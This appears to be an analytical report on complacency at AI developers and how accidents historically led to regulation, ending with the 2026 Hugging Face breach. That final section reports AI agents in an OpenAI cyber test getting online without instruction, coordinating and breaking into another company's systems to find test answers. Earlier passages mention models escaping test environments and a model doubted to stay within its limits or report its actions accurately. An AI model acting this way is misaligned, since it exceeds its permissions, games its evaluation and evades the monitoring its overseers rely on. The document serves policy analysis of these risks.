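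In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If managers at AI companies react the same way, accurate risk estimates may not be enough to keep them cautious.

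Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes and deepwater drilling. All of this is good evidence that a lucky escape can lead to a riskier choice, which is one link in the loop. However, the participants were making one-off decisions with little at stake, whereas a developer's staff argue about their choices for weeks.

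### People who stop checking reliable machines

People also become less watchful when a machine works well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job, which suggests the volunteers had shifted their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more.

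Expertise gives only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

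A more reliable AI system can therefore lead to more missed errors. Suppose 2% of a system's code changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 82% of those. Out of 10,000 changes, they miss 36 errors. If a better system halves the error rate but reviewers relax and catch only 33%, they miss 67.

AI now writes most of the code at some frontier developers, and reviewers have far more to check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. It adds that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee them.

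Companies are automating research mainly because it is useful and their rivals are doing it too, so the trend alone is not evidence of complacency. The public figures on AI-written code don't show how many errors reviewers catch. A developer could measure this by planting known errors in the code and counting the ones reviewers miss, then repeating the test as its models improve.

### Complacency, competition or learning at AI developers

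A developer might loosen a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, because a rival is catching up, or because experience showed that the safeguard did little good. These reasons can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, but a complacent developer should also have become less worried about the risk.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, moved away from such firm commitments. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of two years of experience, in which it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version also provides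 for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

Competition seems at least as important. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a personal defence of the change by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky. He expected the change to upset people who had thought the company was binding itself, but noted that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. None of these explanations depends on AI having turned out safer than Anthropic feared, so the change is weak evidence of complacency, although it did remove a barrier that might have slowed development.

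Testing times are harder to interpret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both could be true. If the faster tests find as many problems as the slow ones did, little has been lost. To check this, OpenAI would have to give some testers the old amount of time and compare what they find.

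OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2 is the closest example of the whole loop. In 2019 the company held back the full model for about nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In a later statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI described its earlier approach as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". It now favours iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what it learns from each to make the next one safe. OpenAI was probably right that it had been too cautious with GPT-2, since the model was weak by today's standards. But it is dangerous to apply the same lesson to systems whose first serious failure could be much worse.

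#### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson made a similar criticism when he left OpenAI in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called the company's culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

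Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

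Robinson was well placed to see how much care went into each launch, but he is one former employee, and others at the company may disagree. His complaint mixes two causes, competition and confidence from past success. A company that rushes from launch to launch may be racing its rivals. One that trusts itself to fix problems as they appear is assuming they will be fixable because past ones were, which is complacent if the next failure could be too large to fix. OpenAI's reply points to real changes, but most of them improve how it finds and corrects failures, which Robinson thinks is the wrong approach to such risks.

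A dispute about OpenAI's staffing is even less conclusive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### How successful prevention hides its own value

A safeguard that prevents every accident leaves the same accident record as one that nobody needed, but its cost is easy to see. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the monitoring works, managers will see the expense every month but few incidents to justify it.

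Little went wrong when the Year 2000 computer bug came due on 1 January 2000, but that alone could not show whether the precautions had worked or had been unnecessary. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing programs that stored years as two digits, and many programmers concluded that the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed out that countries which had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures.

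Developers can get better evidence by recording what their safeguards stop. If monitoring blocks 40 attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment, it is clearly having an effect, even if no agent ever gets out. Developers can also switch off a safeguard in a sealed test and see what happens. Without such evidence, a company that cuts precautions after a year without incidents might be cutting the ones that prevented them.

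### Safeguards tightened without a disaster

Developers have often tightened their safeguards before anything went badly wrong, which they would not have done if complacency dominated. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections, but it turned them on because it could not rule out the need. A complacent company would have taken the lack of evidence as reassurance.

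OpenAI also has safeguards that depend on what a model can do. In September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This rating required stronger protections. Later that month OpenAI dropped its October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately.

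OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though for now OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. Such a rule would directly counter complacency, because a lack of accidents would no longer be enough to justify continuing.

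Anthropic announced a bigger step on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic had also paused other releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had triggered the decision.

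But these later changes followed several safety failures. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped their test environments, and OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as reasons for stronger safeguards. Developers seem to have treated the escapes as disasters that almost happened, the interpretation that made people more careful in the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues. Anthropic was also facing public criticism from safety researchers, so it might not have delayed without pressure.

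Caution may bring commercial rewards too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that responsible practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished the company for slowing down.

### How strong the loop might be

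Nobody has measured the gain of the complacency loop in AI. The experiments on near misses and automation measure only single links in the loop, in other settings. To estimate the whole loop, researchers would need to know how much each incident-free month changes developers' safeguards, and how much those changes speed up development. They would also have to separate these effects from those of rivals' releases, which often come at the same time.

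Dropping one safeguard may directly speed up development only a little. Suppose monitoring raises the compute a training run needs by 20%, and a developer drops it and uses the savings for a larger run. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, 20% more training compute adds about 1.2 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of a minor upgrade. Skipping a six-week delay brings each later model forward by at most six weeks, unless those models also speed up research.

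A run of success could affect risk much more than it affects the speed of development. Each period without an accident encourages people to give AI systems more access and more important work, so a failure that would once have spoiled an experiment might now shut down a hospital. An accident can break the loop by ending the run of success, but by then many more people may be relying on the system.

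## How accidents have led to regulation in other industries

An accident that ends a run of success can also start a balancing loop, in which new rules make companies more careful. This has happened to drug makers, airlines, nuclear utilities and banks, in some cases several times. Their history is the best evidence of how quickly and strongly the loop works.

### From an accident to a rule

In autumn 1937 the American drug company Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the company had labeled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In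 June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths, President Roosevelt signed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The chain from an accident to a change in an industry has seven stages: harm, public agreement on the cause, a place on the political agenda, a ready proposal, a law, enforcement, and a change in what companies do. If each of the first six stages led to the next 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of accidents would change an industry. At 90%, the figure would be 53%.

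Harm may not lead to regulation when nobody knows what caused it. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, was on sale in West Germany for four years before doctors connected it with thousands of children born with missing or shortened limbs. The damage became visible only months after the mother had taken the pill.

Politicians may overlook a harm even when its cause is known, because other problems also demand their attention. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or potentially harmful, concentrated in one place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. A plane crash fits this definition. Air pollution from power stations kills far more people but doesn't fit, because the deaths are spread over time.

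#### Ready proposals

Attention achieves little if nobody has a solution to offer. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that major change needs attention to a problem, a workable proposal, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it, all at the same time. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), who explain his theory, point out that the proposal may have to exist before the attention arrives, because attention often moves on before anyone can develop one. Most of these windows of opportunity close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that some close before there is enough evidence for the available solutions.

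Congress passed the 1938 drug law quickly because most of it was already written. Journalists and consumer groups had been pressing a reluctant Congress to replace the 1906 law, according to FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle over the bill. The deaths ended the deadlock, and Congress also added the requirement for evidence of safety. Oil spill legislation followed a similar course. The House and Senate had disagreed about a national liability law since 1975, and they passed one 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989.

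When an accident helps pass a bill that was already proposed, the bill may not address what went wrong. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market by using safety powers the agency had held since 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver was promoting a drug bill that grew out of hearings on high prices. The bill had stalled, but it passed within three months after newspapers reported in July 1962 how narrowly the country had escaped the drug's harms. Its main new requirement was proof that drugs work, but thalidomide was unsafe, not ineffective as a sedative. Congress also tightened the rules for testing drugs on patients. This was more relevant, because the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the US had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

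#### Fading attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that someone can solve it. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the way things are. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. The old one returns to public view only now and then.

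News coverage after environmental disasters fits this pattern. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, counted *New York Times* articles about several disasters and found that coverage fell to nothing within three years. Congress also lost interest, mentioning the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island 52 times in hearings in 1979 and 1980 but only three times in 1987 and 1988.

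Laws often have to take effect after most people have stopped paying attention. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required tankers in US waters to have double hulls, but it gave owners of some existing ships until 2015 to comply. Companies keep track of a rule's details for as long as it costs them money, while the voters who demanded it usually do not.

### How long six responses took

The times below run from the first reports of sulfanilamide deaths, the withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany, the air collision, the reactor accident, the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and the first 737 MAX crash.

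| Accident | Harm | First notable action | Lasting rule | Effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Days: the FDA seized the remaining bottles | 8 months | Companies had to show that new drugs were safe |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | More than 10,000 children born with malformations, nearly all outside the US | Under two weeks from a doctor's warning to withdrawal in West Germany | 11 months in the US, 7 years in Britain, almost 15 in West Germany | Companies had to prove that drugs work, and fewer new drugs appeared |
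| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | 13 months: Congress created a board to modernise air traffic control | 26 months | One agency took charge of civil and military airspace, and air travel kept growing |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths or injuries | Days: the regulator sent instructions to similar plants | 17 months for new emergency-planning rules | Costly changes to existing plants, and no new construction permits for decades |
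| Financial crisis, 2008 | 8.7 million US jobs lost | Days: a temporary ban on betting against bank shares | 22 months for the main law, over 5 years for one of its central rules | Banks had to hold more capital, though Congress later relaxed some rules |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths in two crashes | 9 days: instructions to pilots | 26 months for a new law | Airlines could not fly the model for 20 months, but flew other aircraft as usual |

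Thalidomide shows that the delay between an accident and regulation depends little on the amount of harm. West Germany had the most victims of any country and took the longest to require companies to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The US had very few victims and acted within a year, because Senator Kefauver's drug bill was already before Congress.

A single accident may also not be enough to bring about regulation. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in airspace that controllers did not monitor, and Congress responded with a temporary board. In April and May 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed a total of 61 people. The day after the May collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill that created the Federal Aviation Agency, and President Eisenhower signed it three months later. Most of the 26-month delay after the Grand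 Canyon collision was therefore due to a lack of pressure on Congress, not the time it took to write and pass the law.

### How an existing regulator can act within days

The 737 MAX was restrained in two ways, at very different speeds. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond if this happened. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA did the same two days later, after satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways.

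The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. Congress passed a law on how the FAA certifies new aircraft more than 21 months after the crash. By the time President Trump signed it in December 2020, Boeing had redesigned the flight-control system involved in the crashes and the FAA had let the aircraft fly again.

The FAA could act fast because it already had the power it needed. Every airliner must have its approval to fly, and the agency can withdraw that approval by order, without a vote. Its staff also knew the aircraft and could tell airlines what had to change before flights resumed. In the sulfanilamide case, the FDA had almost no relevant authority, and it would have had none if the drug had been labeled a "solution" instead of an "elixir".

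Regulators with the authority to act do not always act quickly. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency still let it fly while Boeing worked on one, and a second 737 MAX crashed before the fix was ready. In January 2024, when a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. The two earlier crashes had made the agency and the public much less patient with Boeing.

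A regulator can also lift an emergency order as soon as it is satisfied, which makes an order a better restraint than a statute when the problem turns out to be small or easy to fix. But an order usually covers a single product. Congress had to pass a law to change how much of the safety assessment the FAA could leave to Boeing's own employees. Investigators considered this delegation part of the reason the FAA had approved the faulty design.

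### When the response is too strong

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor core but released very little radiation. Kahn reports that public support for more nuclear plants fell from 57% a month before the accident to 46% a month after it, while opposition rose from 30% to 45%. Politicians reacted less strongly, and in November 1979 the House of Representatives rejected a six-month ban on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. The vote was partly symbolic, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already paused permits until it understood the accident.

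The NRC also went further than Congress on evacuation. In June 1979 the House voted down an amendment to block new operating licences in states without approved emergency plans, but in August 1980 the NRC made adequate emergency plans a condition for a licence. This rule and new requirements for equipment, training and control rooms raised costs and delayed plants under construction. The NRC did not authorise construction of another power reactor until 2012.

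The US nuclear industry was already in serious trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reactor orders had peaked at about 40 in 1973 and fallen to two by 1978, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and building costs rose. The accident and the rules that followed made it much harder for the industry to recover. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had started, so the number of operating reactors kept rising until 1990.

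Coal replaced much of the electricity that nuclear plants would have produced, and coal smoke kills people every year even when plants run normally. The economist Edson Severnini studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company that shut its nuclear plants over safety concerns in 1985. Its coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, air pollution rose around them, and babies born in the worst-affected areas appear to have weighed less. Germany closed eight reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution as fossil fuels replaced nuclear power.

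Stricter rules have benefits that these figures leave out. US reactors became far more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island, and nobody can observe the accidents that better training and equipment may have prevented. Showing that the rules did more harm than good overall would require knowing how likely a much worse accident would have been without them. The case against nearly halting construction is stronger than the case against safer operation, because a country can require better-trained operators and still build reactors.

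In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 drug law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Defenders of the law reply that the decline began before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The FDA later reviewed the products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 30% of them ineffective. People notice the victims of a bad drug more readily than patients who die because no one developed the drug they needed, so responses to visible harm tend to be too cautious.

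Many responses are weak, however. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists responses such as a change of personnel, more monitoring, public disclosure, stricter standards, heavier penalties, a reorganised agency and money for research. Wiener notes that some crises bring only cosmetic change. A minister's resignation, for example, may satisfy the public but leave the dangerous product unchanged. Because a government can set up a committee much faster than it can introduce a safety standard, the speed of a response alone cannot show how well the feedback loop works.

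### When governments loosen the rules again

The main US response to the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010, left regulators to write hundreds of rules. Regulators did not finish one of these, the Volcker rule, which limits banks' bets with their own money, until December 2013, more than five years after the crisis began. By then, bank lobbyists had far more influence over the details than the public did.

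In 2018 Congress relaxed the law, raising the threshold at which the strictest oversight automatically applied to banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old rules imposed heavy costs on medium-sized banks whose failure would not endanger the whole system. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, and the government protected all its depositors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. The older rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could quickly turn into cash. It might have failed anyway, since its losses came from a rapid rise in interest rates, which the Federal Reserve's main stress tests at the time did not cover.

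Congress also loosened the 737 MAX law before one of its deadlines took effect. Aircraft that the FAA certified after December 2022 were supposed to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the 737 MAX by then, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements. Some loosening is sensible, because lawmakers write rules in a hurry after a disaster and learn later which parts were not worth the cost. But a rule can also weaken because people have forgotten why they wanted it, just as developers drop safeguards after a run of success.

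Rules and agencies rarely disappear. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory with 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity in nearly every policy area had a clear peak, usually during or just after the peak in public concern. In the five areas where activity before and after the peak could be compared, the average was 66% higher afterwards. Government did more of most things over this period, so disasters and public alarm may not explain the whole increase, and a new agency is not necessarily a strict one. Still, the result fits Downs's observation that the institutions people create at the height of concern usually outlast it. A regulator is then already in place when the next accident happens, as it was for the second 737 MAX crash.

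### Accidents that changed little

All six cases in the table led to important rules, which is why they are famous. A list like this greatly overstates how reliably accidents lead to regulation. Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents and ten of them lead to major laws. A historian who studies the ten laws will find an accident behind every one and may conclude that accidents cause reform, even though the other 90 accidents led to no major law.

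Scholars of regulation often say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, complain that hardly anyone has tested the claim. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, chose mostly cases in which rules changed, because they wanted to know how change happens, not how often. They suggest mass shootings in the US and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change. They also note that the 1990 programme that cut the pollution behind acid rain needed no crisis.

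In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The regulatory outcome was more typical than those of the famous accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency took until January 2017 to finish new rules on chemical accidents. The next administration delayed them and repealed most of them in 2019, and its successor brought some back in 2024. The rules never covered ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that had exploded.

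#### Studies that start from the events

The best way to avoid the selection problem is to collect every event of a certain kind and see what followed. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) did this for US mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. For each shooting, it compared the change in gun legislation in the state where the shooting happened with the change in other states over the same period. The data included more than 20,000 bills and 3,199 laws.

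A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. It had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions, but in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened them roughly doubled. The shootings drew legislators' attention, but the laws changed in the opposite direction from what a simple balancing loop predicts. Supporters of looser laws argue that armed citizens can stop attackers, so both sides could present their bills as a remedy.

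The comparison between states would miss any change that a shooting caused nationwide. When measuring whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions, Luca and colleagues also had to leave out most of the laws, because the people classifying them disagreed or could not tell. Gun policy is unusually partisan, too. But the study is strong evidence that a surge of bills is a poor predictor of stricter rules.

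A study of natural disasters found a similar result. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared floods, storms and other disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in disaster policy up to 2015. They measured disasters by number, deaths, people affected and economic losses, relative to what each country was used to. About three-quarters of the countries reported better policies, but countries with more or worse disasters improved no more than the others and, if anything, slightly less. Governments may have spent their money on rebuilding instead of prevention.

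Governments graded their own policies in this study, so some of the reported progress may not be real. A large reform may also take more than a few years. The public can't blame a manufacturer for a storm, so the finding is less relevant to accidents caused by companies.

Kahn's study covers only five such accidents, all well known: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He compared how members of the House voted on 15 bills and amendments related to these events with how they voted on other environmental questions in the same year. Members were about 5 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on the measures that followed a disaster.

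The sponsors of the disaster bills had taken the environmentalist side in 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. Committed reformers apparently used the attention to propose tougher measures that their colleagues found harder to accept, so the disasters did not necessarily make politicians care less about the environment. The effect also varied by disaster, and support rose after Love Canal and Bhopal.

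None of these studies estimates how often a serious accident involving a new technology leads to effective regulation. They do show that the rate is far below the 100% that the famous cases suggest, and that the severity of an event poorly predicts the regulatory response.

### What the successful cases had in common

The feedback loop from accidents to regulation has worked best when the victims were visible, the cause was clear, an authority already had the power to act, and a remedy was ready. The second 737 MAX crash met all four conditions. It killed 157 people, its flight data resembled those from the first crash, the FAA could ground the aircraft, and Boeing was already working on new software.

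The financial crisis had millions of victims, but people disagreed about whether to blame banks, borrowers, regulators or low interest rates. Several agencies each supervised part of the system, and no single change would have fixed it. Congress still passed a large law, but much of it took years to come into force. Three Mile Island had no dead or injured to show on television, but a frightening week of news and a regulator with wide powers were enough to produce a very strong response. The four conditions therefore make a response more likely, and usually faster, but a government can act without all of them.

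Mass shootings are a harder test of this list, which comes mainly from cases where accidents did lead to regulation. The victims are visible, everyone knows who fired the gun, and legislators have bills ready. But the two parties don't agree on a remedy, and gun owners and manufacturers have strong reasons to oppose stricter laws. Better air traffic control faced no comparable opposition after the air collisions of the 1950s. Airlines and pilots wanted it as much as their passengers did, and the government paid for most of it.

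## What AI incidents have led to so far

The clearest test of whether an AI accident leads to restraint began in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work separately. Without being told to, they got online, exchanged messages, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

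OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, nearly eight weeks after staff first noticed a problem. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

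Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own and told the public the next day. It published a full technical report on August 26, alongside one from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the two groups to investigate but set limits. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate.

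OpenAI says the incident should never have happened and was a "warning shot" for the whole industry, because other companies' models will soon have similar abilities. It now wants California to strengthen its AI safety law, though it opposed a stricter bill in 2024.

### How Congress responded

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

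The Senate started later, on September 10, when Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). The same day, Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI told both senators that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

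The breach was only one reason for this activity. Two days before Hawley's announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Hawley's letter cited warnings from Anthropic's researchers. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who say Coxon's resignation largely motivated the most serious bill under negotiation in the Senate. Coxon's warning may therefore have moved some senators more than the breach did, though it might have attracted less notice if the breach had not come first.

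That bill would have restrained AI developers. Senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But the talks stalled by September 29. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were leading them, said no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Within two days, a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

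Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation. Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, as other companies do. Senators were more divided over whether to slow development. Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the US did, and Democrat Gary Peters also worried about falling behind. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

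### Whether existing law applies

The day before the hearing, a public interest group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. The group wants an injunction, not damages. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's computer access law, knowingly or through "willful blindness". OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

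A court could restrain OpenAI without waiting for Congress, but the law on hacking assumes a human hacker. Under the main federal statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not bring a hacking charge in such a case under the current law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

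Each new incident weakens that defence. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. Since the start of 2026, defendants in California have also been unable to avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Existing law could therefore become a stronger restraint as incidents accumulate, even without new legislation, but court cases usually take years.

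State officials have acted too. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the breach. In a separate case, Florida's attorney general asked a court on September 28 to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

### How far the chain got

The table compares the Hugging Face case with the seven stages between an accident and a change in an industry. Day counts start from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21.

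| Stage | What happened | Timing | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took some private data | 10 days before disclosure | Yes, though small |
| Agreement on the cause | OpenAI accepted responsibility, then published a full report | Day 0, day 36 | Mostly |
| Political agenda | House bill, Senate investigation, Senate hearing | Days 2, 51 and 71 | Yes |
| Ready proposal | Several competing bills | From day 2 | No agreed version |
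| Law | Congress passed none before the election | 105 days without one | No |
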